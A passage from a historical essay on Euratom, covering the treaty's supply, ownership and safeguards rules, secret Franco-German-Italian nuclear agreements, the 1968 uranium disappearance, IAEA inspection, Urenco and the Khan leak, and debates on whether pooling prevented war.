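Mollet and Adenauer met in Paris in early November, at the height of the crisis. Adenauer accepted that the treaty would let France do research leading to a nuclear test in four years. He also accepted a Euratom monopoly on buying nuclear materials, though Mollet agreed to exceptions. Mollet promised to finish both treaties at the same time. They did not commit to a common enrichment plant, and France began planning its own.

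In January 1957 Adenauer conceded the rest and agreed that inspections would not cover national defence facilities. In February he also accepted common ownership of special fissile material, on condition that whoever held it could use it without limit. The Six signed the Euratom and common market treaties in Rome on 25 March. Adenauer had given up equal treatment mainly to get the common market, so Euratom's terms depended heavily on the other treaty.

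### The treaty's rules on supply and ownership

The treaty's main rules on materials have changed little since the Six agreed them. Article 52 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives a Supply Agency an option on all ores, source materials (chiefly natural uranium) and special fissile materials produced in the Community, so producers must normally offer the agency their output before using, moving or storing it. The agency also has the exclusive right to sign supply contracts for these materials, whether they come from inside or outside the Community.

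Users tell the Agency how much nuclear material they need and what they intend to use it for, and the Agency shares out supplies proportionally if there is not enough (Article 60). This resembles the rationing in the coal and steel treaty, but the Agency can intervene between buyer and seller without a declared shortage.

The treaty also contains the exceptions that Mollet conceded. If the Agency cannot deliver in reasonable time, or only at an excessive price, users may buy directly from abroad for a year, and the Commission can renew that permission (Article 66). Producers may keep special fissile material for their own needs (Article 62). West Germany had wanted this kind of protection because it feared that an agency under French influence might leave it short of supplies.

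Article 52 also forbids the Agency to favour one use over another, unless a use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions. A French weapons laboratory could therefore order uranium on the same terms as a power station, and the Agency could not refuse just because the laboratory was making bombs.

The ownership rules are weaker than they look. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version* makes special fissile material the property of the Community, but Article 87 gives states, people and firms an unlimited right to use and consume material they have properly acquired, as long as they obey the treaty's other rules. A power company that holds enriched uranium can burn it in its reactor. The company also gains or loses when the uranium's value changes, because Article 89 requires the accounts to leave the Community with no gain or loss.

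Mallard (2010), in *Crafting the Nuclear World Order (1950-1975)*, describes the Community's ownership of fissile material as formal property without the usual property rights. The Community can enforce its claim to the material only after someone has broken the safeguards. Monnet's committee had wanted ownership to prevent anyone from using fuel for a bomb, but under the treaty ownership mainly provides a legal basis for taking material away from violators.

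### Inspectors, sanctions and the defence exemption

Euratom's inspection powers went well beyond those of the High Authority. Under Articles 78 and 79 of the *Consolidated version*, operators must describe their installations to the Commission and keep records of all the nuclear material they use, produce or move. Monnet's committee had proposed that operators need the Commission's permission to build, but the treaty requires its approval only for the methods they use to separate plutonium from used fuel. The Commission may require operators to deposit special fissile material they are not using (Article 80), but must return it when they ask.

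Euratom inspectors may at any time enter any place where people handle safeguarded material, see the data and question the staff (Article 81). The Commission has to consult a government only before an inspector's first visit to the country. If someone refuses an inspector entry, the president of the Court must decide within three days whether to order the inspection. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and ask for approval afterwards. High Authority inspectors who were refused could only start the slow procedure for fines.

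Article 83 lists four sanctions against firms, in order of severity:

- a warning;
- the loss of financial or technical help;
- up to four months under an administrator, whom the Commission and the firm's government choose together;
- the removal of some or all of the firm's nuclear material.

Withdrawing nuclear material could be much more effective than a fine, because a firm cannot make a bomb with material it no longer has. But an appeal suspends any sanction unless the Court orders otherwise, and governments have to enforce it. If a government ignores an order to end a breach, the Commission or another member state can take it directly to the Court (Article 82). So Euratom could act faster than the High Authority against a dishonest firm, but it depended almost as much on governments' good faith.

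Article 84 contains the exemption that France wanted. Safeguards may not cover material meant for defence once it is being specially processed for that purpose or is in a military establishment under an operational plan. Article 86 gives the Community ownership only of material under safeguards, so the Community does not own the plutonium in a French warhead.

### Why checking declarations did not ban weapons

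Article 77 requires the Commission to make sure that users do not divert materials from "their intended uses as declared by the users". Mallard calls this "control of conformity", in which inspectors compare what a user does with what the user declared. American inspectors of the time applied "control of finality", checking that nobody was using the material for any military purpose.

Suppose a French plant separates 10 kilograms of plutonium and declares 6 for reactor research and 4 for weapons. Euratom's rules allow this, and would also allow the plant to declare all 10 for weapons, whereas a ban on military use would forbid even the 4. The inspectors check that the 6 kilograms are still in the research programme, and if 1 of them has gone to a weapons laboratory, they report a diversion. They can also count the other 4 kilograms until the special processing for defence begins.

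Foreign suppliers could impose stricter terms. If the United States sold Euratom uranium on condition that nobody used it for weapons, Article 77 required the Commission to enforce that condition. Mallard argues that American senators may not have realised that material sold to West Germany for peaceful use could later pass to France and end up in warheads. The treaty's text casts doubt on whether it could, because the Commission had to enforce the condition in every member state. France was most clearly free to make weapons from uranium that came without foreign conditions, especially its own.

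The same rule was much more restrictive in West Germany. A German firm that declared a plan to make bombs would have exposed a breach of Adenauer's 1954 promise, and one that hid such a plan would have made a false declaration to Euratom. In practice, checking West German declarations came close to checking for a weapons programme, while checking French ones did not.

### The secret agreements of 1957 and 1958

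While the Six were completing a treaty on peaceful atomic energy, some of them were also discussing weapons. According to Mallard, France and West Germany signed a secret agreement on military cooperation in February 1957, a month before the Six signed the treaty in Rome. Italy joined in November. In May 1958 France secretly offered both countries a part in producing enriched uranium. Mallard follows the French historian Georges-Henri Soutou, who believes the three governments meant to make warheads and own them jointly.

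Adenauer's promise did not clearly rule out a joint project in France. Such a project could have given West Germany access to nuclear weapons, a possibility that Strauss, by then defence minister, had wanted to preserve.

Mallard thinks these agreements show that Euratom's drafters wanted to prevent each country from building its own bomb but hoped that a united Europe would eventually have one, with American help. In his view, they kept the treaty opaque so that insiders would understand it one way and the public another. Monnet's envoys told the Americans that Euratom would buy six American power plants and the fuel to run them, a claim Mallard calls largely deception. Eisenhower and Dulles knew of the secret agreements and advised the Europeans not to reveal them until Congress had approved an American agreement with Euratom, which it did in 1958.

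Skogmar sees Euratom mainly as a bargain between France, West Germany and the United States, which each had different aims. A nuclear agreement was probably necessary for the common market. Skogmar concludes that, in the long run, Euratom chiefly helped to verify that West Germany had no nuclear weapons, until the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than a decade later.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because Skogmar's conclusion is about what Euratom became and Mallard's is about what its drafters intended. Mallard is right that the treaty does not ban weapons and that three of its signatories soon planned to make them. But the drafters are unlikely to have shared one hidden purpose. Monnet's committee had publicly asked for rules that would have prevented a French bomb, and Skogmar reports that Monnet did not want a European one either, because he thought American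 protection was enough. The French defence committee had rejected a European nuclear force in 1955.

Mallard also treats the French interest in enrichment as proof of a military aim. Military plans were part of it, but reactors could use enriched uranium too, and France did not want to depend on American supplies. The timing of the secret agreements suggests a simpler explanation, that French officials may have been looking elsewhere for money and partners. France failed to get a common enrichment plant through Euratom in November 1956, and three months later it signed the first agreement with West Germany.

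De Gaulle returned to power in June 1958 and broke off the three-way cooperation. France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. The bomb's plutonium came from France's own reactors, which ran on natural uranium and needed no enrichment plant. The test came earlier than even the French version of the moratorium would have allowed, but the treaty contained no moratorium, so France broke no Euratom rule.

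### Pooling with a member that is already building a weapon

How much control each country accepted depended largely on its own plans for a bomb. Britain had tested one in 1952 and stayed out of Euratom. Elli (2006), in *A politically-tinted rationality*, shows that British atomic officials wanted freedom in their research and that protecting military work was among their main concerns, though pride in British reactors also affected their judgment. France was preparing a bomb and joined after the others had agreed to exempt that work. West Germany had promised not to make a bomb and accepted inspection of its whole nuclear industry. Euratom therefore had the least control over France, the member most likely to build a weapon.

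The other five could have refused the exemption, but Skogmar thinks France would then probably have rejected Euratom, and perhaps the common market too. The vote of July 1956 supports this. Mollet had belonged to the committee that wanted to renounce the bomb, yet as prime minister he had to promise the Assembly that the French programme would go ahead.

An earlier agreement among the Six probably would not have stopped France from seeking a bomb. In 1955 France had only a small budget and some studies, both secret, but its leaders already refused to give up the option of building one. West Germany had promised to give up that option in the bargain that ended its occupation, but nobody could offer France anything comparable. The humiliation at Suez made French leaders want a bomb even more.

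Spaak was right that the system could not restrain a member that was free to do military nuclear work. France, not Euratom, decided which French plants were military, and so how much the other members could see. The system was still useful despite this exemption, because Euratom could account for nuclear material in West Germany. This required West Germany to accept unequal rules. Its reasons for doing so had little to do with atomic energy. Above all, it wanted the common market and depended on American protection.

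German fears that the pool would pay for French weapons proved largely unfounded. Euratom did not finance the enrichment plant, and France's first bomb did not need it. If the Six had agreed to build a plant together, they might well have helped France towards more powerful weapons while calling the project civilian. Keeping the plant's product under common control, as some American officials had proposed for a plant in the Saar, could have limited that risk. But France wanted a plant partly to free itself from American conditions, so it had little reason to accept European ones instead.

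The secret agreements would have dealt with the inequality in another way, by sharing the weapon itself. West Germany and Italy would have gained some say over it, and France money and technical help. But the three governments had no common institution with authority over the project, and France controlled the essential plants and knowledge. De Gaulle could therefore end it without asking the Court, the Commission or the other two governments.

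## Euratom's supply and inspection powers in practice

Euratom started work in January 1958. Its two main tasks were to help the Six build a nuclear industry together, buying their fuel through one agency, and to check that nobody diverted nuclear material from its declared use. The first task had largely failed within ten years, but Euratom still carries out inspections.

### A target of 15 million kilowatts

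On 16 November 1956, while the Suez crisis was disrupting Europe's oil supplies, the foreign ministers of the Six asked three men how much atomic energy their countries could soon produce. The Three Wise Men, as they became known, were Louis Armand, who ran the French railways, Franz Etzel, vice-president of the High Authority, and Francesco Giordani, who had headed Italy's nuclear research committee. Their 1957 report, *A target for Euratom*, recommended that nuclear power stations gradually replace those burning coal and oil. CVCE's *The failure of Euratom* explains that they expected Europe's energy imports to double or even triple within a few years, and feared that other countries would use oil to put pressure on Europe.

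A Target for Euratom, a 1957 report co-written by Louis Armand, proposed 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by 1967. The power reactors that the Six ordered over the next few years mostly produced between 150,000 and 300,000 kilowatts, so reaching the target would have taken fifty to a hundred of them. Little more than a year after the report, Armand, by then the first president of Euratom's Commission, admitted that the Six would probably miss the target. The governments had not yet considered the report, some were short of money, and nuclear plants were proving more expensive than planned. France also hoped to find plenty of oil in the Sahara.

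Armand expected American help to limit the delay to a few years. In 1958 Euratom and the United States agreed on a joint programme in which the Americans would supply enriched uranium and lend money for about six power stations with a total capacity of a million kilowatts. Utilities built three of them, at Garigliano in Italy, Gundremmingen in Bavaria and Chooz in France.

Cheap oil did the most to undermine the programme. The Suez Canal reopened in 1957, oil prices fell, and unsold coal piled up at pits in Belgium and the Ruhr. A utility choosing a power station in 1960 had little reason to pay extra for a nuclear one. By 1967 the Six had built only a small fraction of the 15 million kilowatts.

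### Rival reactors and a shrinking budget

Governments also disagreed about what kind of reactor to build. France had designed reactors that ran on natural uranium, so they needed no American fuel, and they made plutonium that France could use in bombs. Most of the other members preferred American reactors, which ran on slightly enriched uranium and were cheaper to build. Euratom's researchers worked on a third design, called Orgel, at a new joint research centre in Ispra, Italy.

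Journalists called this the war of the reactor systems. According to CVCE's *The causes of the failure*, Europe was turning from natural to imported enriched uranium by the mid-1960s because natural-uranium reactors cost too much. Orgel never became a power station, and France gave up its own design in 1969. By then, European manufacturers were building American reactors under licence from General Electric and Westinghouse, without needing Euratom.

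Euratom's Commission also tried to organise a joint fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fissile material than it uses. It was to produce 1,000 megawatts, far more than any reactor the Six were then running. *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, which looks at French and Italian industry, attributes much of the difficulty to the members' unequal industries. Countries with a strong industry had little reason to share their lead, and weaker partners were unwilling to pay for a design that would mostly bring orders to French or German firms.

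The same quarrel spread to the budget. Euratom financed its research through five-year plans, and from 1965 the governments argued seriously about what the money should buy. In 1966 Eduardo Battaglia, an Italian vice-president of the European Parliament, said Euratom was failing because it could not rise above its members' national ambitions. The second five-year plan ran out in 1967 with nothing to replace it, so the ministers agreed on a budget for a single year. On 20 December 1968 they reached another temporary compromise, which kept the research centres open but did not settle what they were for.

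The nuclear industry was at first so new that few firms had anything to lose from pooling it, but this advantage lasted only a few years. Once each government had a research agency, a preferred reactor and manufacturers waiting for orders, it defended them much as it defended its steel mills.

### The Supply Agency signs other people's contracts

Euratom's Supply Agency opened in 1960. The negotiators had given it strong powers because they expected uranium to be scarce. But the United States was cutting its military purchases of uranium, and mine operators around the world were looking for customers.

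The Agency therefore adopted a simplified procedure, under which a power company finds a supplier, negotiates the price and sends the Agency the contract to sign. Almost all trade has worked this way since. The Agency learns who is buying what and can refuse to sign, but it has never been the central buyer that Monnet's committee had in mind.

France stopped using the Agency for some transactions. The treaty provided for a review of the supply rules after seven years. The Council had neither confirmed nor replaced them, so the French government argued that they had lapsed in 1965. The Commission sued, and in 1971 the Court held that the rules still applied and that France had broken them. The judgment preserved the Agency's legal monopoly, but by then French buyers had been bypassing the Agency for several years.

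The Agency became more active after the Soviet Union broke up and cheap uranium from Russia and its neighbours reached the market. It tried to limit this uranium to roughly a fifth of what Community utilities used. When the Agency restricted a contract held by Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, a German power company, the company went to court and lost. The right to sign contracts gives the Agency some control, even though it rarely refuses to sign one.

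Russia is again the Agency's main concern. The Euratom Supply Agency's *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes significant progress by utilities in finding other suppliers. Some utilities still depend on Russian technology, and Europe still relies on Russia for certain medical isotopes and for conversion, the chemical step that turns uranium concentrate into a gas for enrichment. In May 2025 the European Commission published a plan to end Russian energy imports, including restrictions on new Russian uranium contracts that need the Agency's signature. This would make the Agency more useful than it was for most of its history, though for a purpose unconnected to relations among the Six.

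### How the inspectors keep track of uranium

The details of the safeguards have changed since 1958, but the basic method is still bookkeeping. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a lawyer at the European Commission, describes the system in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The current rules are in *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974*, which took effect on 6 July 2025.

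A company that makes reactor fuel first sends the Commission a description of its plant, known as the basic technical characteristics, and later reports any changes. It also sends a programme of activities so that inspectors know what to expect. The Commission can then set particular safeguard provisions for that plant, such as where the company must measure its uranium and when it must count its stock.

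For the accounts, the plant consists of one or more "material balance areas". The company measures all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each area and reports the changes to the Commission. At regular intervals, usually once a year, it stops and takes a physical inventory. The calculation is then simple:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − stock actually counted

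If the plant starts the year with 10,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 6,000 and ships 5,500, its books should show 10,500. If the staff count only 10,492, then 8 kilograms are unaccounted for. This need not mean theft, because scales and chemical tests are never exact and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. If the normal error is 15 kilograms a year, a shortage of 8 is unremarkable. But a shortage of 8 kilograms every year for five years adds up to 40. Independent errors of 15 kilograms a year partly cancel out and would typically add up to about 34 (15 times the square root of 5), so the inspectors would want an explanation for the 40, even though no single year looked suspicious.

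Inspectors then visit to check whether the accounts match the material in the plant. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*, written when Britain was still a member, they check the operator's records, supporting documents and physical stock. They take samples and use measuring instruments, surveillance equipment and tamper-proof seals. If the seal on a container of fuel is unbroken, they don't have to measure its contents again at every visit.

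Inspectors usually announce their visits, partly because diverting material from an ordinary power reactor is technically difficult. They made 82 visits with no notice or at most 48 hours' notice in 2020, and 62 in 2021, according to Commission figures in the Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin. Some of these were joint visits with inspectors from the United Nations' International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

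The 2025 regulation extends the reporting duties to more users, including operators that dismantle old plants or dispose of waste. It also sets stricter reporting rules for material that would be more useful in a weapon.

This method is good at finding discrepancies between a declaration and a plant, but much worse at finding undeclared plants. Mildenstein notes that Euratom inspectors do not routinely take the environmental samples that could reveal traces of secret work.

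### Penalties for poor bookkeeping

Between 1990 and 2006 the Commission penalised operators in eight cases, four of them in Britain, two in Spain, and one each in France and West Germany. Seven operators received only a warning, and the Commission warned another in 2021. Mildenstein lists no case in which the Commission used its most severe power, which is to take nuclear material away.

The heaviest penalty fell on Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany. The Commission placed the company under administration in August 1990, apparently because it had mistakenly shipped 130 kilograms of enriched uranium to the United States, an error a British member of parliament described in Hansard (1991). The company took the Commission to court and lost in 1993.

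An incident at Greifswald, in eastern Germany, shows how ordinary such mistakes can be. In November 1996 the plant's operator opened a supposedly empty container and found a fuel assembly inside. The plant had sent the assembly to the United States earlier that year, and the Americans had apparently returned it by accident. Inspectors from Euratom and the IAEA happened to be there on a routine visit and quickly sealed it, as an Irish minister told parliament (Oireachtas (1996)), but it was the operator who discovered the mistake.

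These cases pointed more to carelessness than to a weapons programme. The safeguards may have deterred people from diverting material, or nobody in these countries may have wanted to divert it. We cannot tell which from the penalties. The most serious known loss of uranium from the Community happened much earlier.

### Two hundred tonnes disappear at sea

In March 1968 a small West German chemical company, Asmara Chemie of Wiesbaden, ordered about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate from a large Belgian mining group. Asmara said it would use the uranium as a catalyst in making petrochemicals, after another company had treated it. Asmara first planned to have it treated in Morocco, but exporting uranium from the Community required the Commission's permission. It then named a company in Milan that sold dyes to the textile industry to do the work instead. Shipping the drums of uranium from Antwerp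 to Genoa counted as trade between two member countries, even though they would travel by sea.

The Supply Agency had to approve the contract. The official in charge, a lawyer with no nuclear training, spoke informally to the seller and asked Euratom's technical staff whether uranium could work as a catalyst, and they said it could. Nobody checked whether Asmara, which had a few cramped rooms off a courtyard, could handle 200 tonnes of uranium, or whether the Milan company had the equipment to treat it. The Agency approved the sale on 30 October.

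A ship called the *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp with the drums on 17 November but never reached Genoa. On 2 December it appeared at Iskenderun in Turkey with an empty hold, and its log later turned out to be missing two pages.

Euratom should have received a report from Milan that the uranium had arrived. When none came, officials wrote to the company, and when it did not answer, they blamed the Italian post. It took them about seven months to be sure the uranium was gone. The head of safeguards then questioned Asmara, which replied that it had been buying for a client whose name was a commercial secret. Euratom could do little more than refer the matter to the police in West Germany, Belgium and Italy, who did not recover the uranium either. At the end of 1969 the members of the Commission discussed the affair in secret and closed the file.

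The story leaked in 1977, and that July a British member of parliament asked about it in the House of Commons (Hansard (1977)). Many journalists and officials have concluded that Israel's secret service organised the purchase and the crew moved the drums to an Israeli ship near Cyprus. The uranium would have suited the reactor at Dimona, which could turn some of it into plutonium for weapons. An Israeli agent arrested in Norway in 1973 reportedly told police that he had owned the ship and that it had carried the uranium to Israel, but he later denied confessing. The Israeli government has always denied responsibility.

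Euratom's accounts eventually showed what was missing, because the Belgian seller had recorded a shipment and nobody had recorded its arrival. The main failure in detection was the delay. A telephone call to Milan in December might have exposed the plot within weeks, though the uranium would already have been gone. To prevent the loss, the Supply Agency would have had to ask harder questions before it approved the sale, which was unlikely because it habitually signed contracts that others had arranged.

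Theft by someone outside the Community is also a different problem from cheating by a member. Inspectors could return to a German fuel plant the following month, but they had no authority over a Liberian-registered ship on the open sea. Because of the Commission's secrecy, other governments could not learn from the failure.

### The dispute over self-inspection

While Euratom was losing the uranium, its members were resisting inspection by another body, the IAEA. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA safeguards. This applied to five of the Six. France already had the bomb and did not join the treaty until 1992.

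The Soviet Union objected to Euratom doing the checking because it regarded this as self-inspection. Euratom's inspectors came from several countries, so West Germans were not simply inspecting West Germans, but all those countries belonged to the same alliance. The secret agreements of 1957 and 1958, in which France, West Germany and Italy planned nuclear work together, suggest that the objection was reasonable, since members of a pool can watch each other closely and still agree to hide something from everyone else.

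The five had their own objections. Their companies worried that foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and did not want two sets of inspections. The five also feared that IAEA inspectors would examine West German and Italian plants but not French ones, which would divide a Community that was supposed to apply the same rules to everyone. The disagreement was so serious that the American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 left the safeguards article blank. The final text lets states make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which gave the five a way to keep Euratom. They signed the treaty but delayed ratifying it until they had negotiated such an agreement.

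Euratom, its members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Brussels in April 1973. The EU diplomatic service's *Implementation Progress Report 2025* calls it the first such agreement with a group of states. Besides Denmark and Ireland, which had joined Euratom by then, five of the signatories were members without nuclear weapons. Those five ratified the treaty in 1975, and the agreement took effect in 1977.

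Euratom still collects the operators' reports and keeps the central accounts. It sends the IAEA monthly lists of changes in stocks, and later the balances and inventories. The IAEA has to make its own measurements and reach its own conclusions, but it must take account of how well Euratom's system works. Under a protocol, the IAEA should take part in Euratom's routine inspections where possible, and observe them instead of repeating the work.

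At first, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom to most plants, to watch the Euratom inspectors. At the most sensitive plants, such as those that enriched uranium or handled plutonium, the two organisations formed joint teams. They still duplicated much of the work. In 1992 they agreed to share equipment and laboratories and to follow the principle of "one job, one person", with enough checks for each to reach its own conclusions.

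The IAEA has since gained powers that Euratom lacks. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear work, and governments negotiated an additional protocol to help find such programmes. The protocol has applied to Euratom's members since April 2004. It lets IAEA inspectors visit any part of a nuclear site, sometimes with less than two hours' notice, and take environmental samples elsewhere. Mildenstein writes in the Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin that Euratom is little more than an "information broker" in this work.

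The IAEA and the Commission can still help each other. The 2021 warning came about after IAEA inspectors used their wider access and found undeclared material in a member state. The operator had recorded it as used up, thrown away or sent to waste, but was storing it badly on the site. The IAEA took no enforcement action, but the Commission did because it can penalise a company directly.

Euratom's inspections cover all civilian nuclear material in France, while the IAEA, under a separate agreement, inspects only certain French installations. Neither inspects the material that France has set aside for defence.

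### Urenco and the stolen centrifuge designs

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany chose a narrower kind of pooling for enrichment. Each was developing the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that pushes the heavier uranium towards the wall so that operators can draw off gas slightly richer in uranium-235. Centrifuges use far less electricity than the enrichment plants of the 1950s, and they are easier to hide because they take up less space.

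In March 1970 the three governments signed a treaty in Almelo, a Dutch town where they planned one of the first plants. Their joint company, Urenco, followed in 1971. A committee of the three governments supervises the collaboration and decides unanimously on matters such as security and sharing the technology with other countries. The governments promised that nothing from the project would help a state without nuclear weapons to get them. Euratom and the IAEA inspect the Dutch and German plants. Euratom's safeguards also covered the British plant until the end of 2020, after Britain had left the Community.

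Urenco pooled one technology among three partners, who all had something to contribute and shared the ownership and profits. It did not depend on a supranational authority that could overrule governments. West Germany gained a share in enrichment without building a national plant, and Urenco's first plant on German soil, at Gronau, opened only in 1985. Because the three countries worked together, Britain and the Netherlands could see what the Germans were doing.

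Urenco has outlasted Euratom's industrial plans by more than fifty years. In March 2024 it began building an eighth hall at Almelo, which will raise the plant's capacity by 15 percent, according to the WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*. France, which had wanted a common enrichment plant in 1956, first built a large one with other partners, using the older method. In 2006 the French company Areva bought half of the business that makes Urenco's centrifuges.

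Urenco also suffered one of the most damaging leaks in nuclear history. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam laboratory that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo, helping to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. Colleagues grew suspicious, and in 1975 the laboratory moved him to less sensitive work. That December he left for Pakistan with knowledge of the designs and the firms that supplied the parts.

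Pakistan used centrifuges based on these designs to make highly enriched uranium, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the prosecutors had not properly served the summons.

Safeguards could not have caught this, because inspectors check uranium accounts and Khan could copy drawings without taking any uranium. Security clearances and limits on access might have stopped him, but these were the responsibility of the Dutch authorities and the companies. Pooling may have made leaks harder to prevent, since documents had to move between three countries and their subcontractors, though a single national programme could have leaked in the same way.

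### Did Euratom keep West Germany from building a bomb?

Mildenstein cites earlier research showing that the Six included safeguards mainly so that they could import American uranium, because the United States insisted on peaceful use. The safeguards were also meant to prevent a German bomb. Euratom's inspectors were in West German plants for years before the 1973 agreement, and their presence was a real obstacle to secretly diverting enough material for a weapon, because doing so would have meant deceiving them.

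The Euratom treaty did not ban nuclear weapons. West Germany stayed non-nuclear because of Adenauer's 1954 promise, its dependence on American protection, the conditions on American fuel and, from 1975, its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All of these would have existed without Euratom, and the United States or the IAEA would probably have inspected West Germany's nuclear plants.

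Euratom mostly confirmed a choice that West Germany had made for other reasons. Still, a French government wondering about work in a German laboratory could rely on regular accounts and on multinational inspectors, who would have made a secret change of course riskier. Euratom reassured West Germany's partners more than its adversaries. The Soviet Union, which had the strongest objections to a German bomb, did not accept Euratom's assurances and wanted the IAEA to check.

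### A Euratom for the Middle East

In 2008, when several Arab governments were planning nuclear power and France was keen to sell them reactors, Mallard asked whether Euratom could be a model for the region. He argued that a supranational authority would do more to prevent the spread of weapons than looser cooperation. He found the treaty useful for its safeguards against diversion by governments or private groups, its ways for neighbours to reassure each other when they start nuclear research, and its guaranteed supplies of fuel. He also warned that drafters would have to avoid some of the treaty's weaknesses.

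Euratom's record is stronger on accounting and inspection, which have lasted, than on supply, because its Supply Agency has seldom had to guarantee anyone's fuel. The exemption for defence would be a bigger problem in the Middle East. The Six could tolerate it because West Germany accepted inspection while France built a bomb. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and has never put Dimona under full safeguards, and Iran and the Arab states seem unlikely to open their own plants on those terms. The Six also had an American guarantee, a working court and a common market to bargain with.

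In the spring of 2025 American and Iranian negotiators considered a regional consortium to enrich uranium, somewhat like Urenco. Iran wanted to keep enriching on its own soil, and the American government would not accept that. In June Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The EEAS reports that the European Union continued that year to support a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and held a meeting with a United Nations research institute on how countries outside the region could help.

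## Did pooling make war impractical? The evidence on the disputed points

France and West Germany never fought each other after 1945. All three explanations predict this, so it cannot show which is right, but their other predictions differ. If the pool worked by denial, coal and steel must still have determined who could wage war in the 1950s. If it worked through interdependence, closely tied economies should fight less in general, and the ties between French and German steelmakers before 1939 should have had some restraining effect. If American power kept the peace, West Germany should have got on just as well with allies that stayed outside the pool. The recovery account predicts least about war, implying mainly that peace did not depend on how well the High Authority did its job.

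### Was steel still the bottleneck?

Steel matters most in long wars. When Britain went to war with Germany in 1914, it at first let its firms keep exporting steel, cotton and jute to the enemy. MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* explains that food and finished weapons help an army as soon as they arrive, but raw materials take time to become weapons, and the British expected the war to end first. The war lasted longer than they expected, but their reasoning was sound.

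By the mid-1950s planners again expected a short war. From December 1954 NATO planned to use nuclear weapons from the start of a war with the Soviet Union, so armies would have fought mostly with what they had on the first day. France and West Germany had no nuclear weapons of their own in the 1950s, so a war between them could in theory have lasted long enough for steel to matter. But the United States seems unlikely to have let two allies fight for years while they faced the Soviet army. After 1960 France could also have answered a West German attack with an atomic bomb, which took very little steel to make.

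The production figures also count against denial. In 1945 French officials thought 6 million tonnes of steel a year was enough for all of Germany. West Germany alone made about 12 million tonnes in 1950 and 34 million in 1960, when the total included the Saar. French output rose from just under 9 million to about 17 million over the same period. If steel output had still measured the danger, France would have been much less safe in 1960 than in 1950, yet its relations with West Germany had improved.

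Neither country depended on the other for supplies as it had before the war. World steel output grew from about 190 million tonnes in 1950, almost half of it made in the United States, to nearly 350 million in 1960. In 1957 the Six mined about 250 million tonnes of coal and bought more than 30 million from the United States. A member that broke with the pool would have needed American consent to buy from the United States.

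Oil gave the United States even more leverage over Western Europe, which had to import the fuel for its tanks, trucks and aircraft. In the Suez crisis, the United States withheld emergency oil and financial help until Britain and France agreed to withdraw, which was far stronger pressure than the High Authority could put on a member.

This considerably strengthens the case for American power and leaves denial explaining little beyond the first few years. It affects the case for early warning less, since unusual orders for armour plate could still have revealed rearmament. French military intelligence reports from the 1950s would help to settle this. If analysts used coal and steel returns to judge West German strength, those industries still mattered to the people whose fears the pool was supposed to calm. If they counted only divisions, aircraft and nuclear laboratories, steel had become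 a minor concern.

### The steel cartel of 1926

French and German steelmakers had joined together once before, in September 1926, when they formed the International Steel Cartel with producers from Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar. According to Kaiser, the cartel began with the German steel magnate Fritz Thyssen and with Émile Mayrisch, who ran the Luxembourg company ARBED. They wanted to solve a commercial problem created when the Versailles treaty took Luxembourg out of the German customs union. But Mayrisch was also working for reconciliation, through a Franco-German committee set up the same year.

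The cartel gave each country's industry a share of total output and fined it four dollars for every tonne above that share. German firms had the most idle capacity, so they exceeded their share most often, paid most of the fines and resented it. The arrangement broke down in the Depression. From 1933 a second cartel shared out exports instead of output. British firms joined in 1935, and the cartel lasted until the war.

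Serious people expected such agreements to help keep the peace. Arthur Salter, a British official who had worked closely with Monnet during the First World War, argued in 1932 that cartels created interests across frontiers that would counter "competitive nationalism". After Hitler took power, the British government hoped that cartels might moderate Germany's foreign policy.

That hope failed even though the steel ties lasted, which is a problem for anyone who relies on interdependence to prevent war. French and German firms were still dividing up export markets in 1939, while their governments prepared for war. Some of the ties even survived the fighting. When the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, a Nazi state company, tried to take over ARBED during the occupation, Hermann Josef Abs of the Deutsche Bank bought shares to protect it. German trustees who ran French foundries stayed on good enough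 terms with local businessmen that some of the businessmen testified for them after 1945.

A defender of the later pool can answer that the cartel was a private contract that placed no duty on any government, had no court, and let no outside official inspect a mill. It also existed to protect sellers, whereas the treaty of 1951 promised buyers equal access to coal and steel. These differences were large on paper but smaller in the daily running of the market, partly because some of the same people were involved. Tony Rollman, who had worked for the cartel's secretariat in 1935–36, became the High Authority's director for steel.

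The most important difference was probably the German government's aims rather than the design of either arrangement. Hitler's government wanted to overturn the European settlement, while Adenauer's wanted a respected place in it. The cartel's failure is therefore strong evidence against the idea that business ties are enough to keep the peace. It is only weak evidence against a treaty between governments, because the Coal and Steel Community never had to deal with a member like Germany in 1936. Nobody can know whether its treaty would have done better.

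### Pairs of states inside and outside the pool

Comparing West Germany's relations with several countries gives a rough test of whether peace followed membership.

| Pair | Both in the pool? | Both in NATO? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and West Germany, from 1955 | Yes | Yes | Peace |
| Britain and West Germany, 1955–72 | No | Yes | Peace |
| Norway and West Germany, from 1955 | No | Yes | Peace |
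| Austria and West Germany, from 1955 | No | No | Peace |
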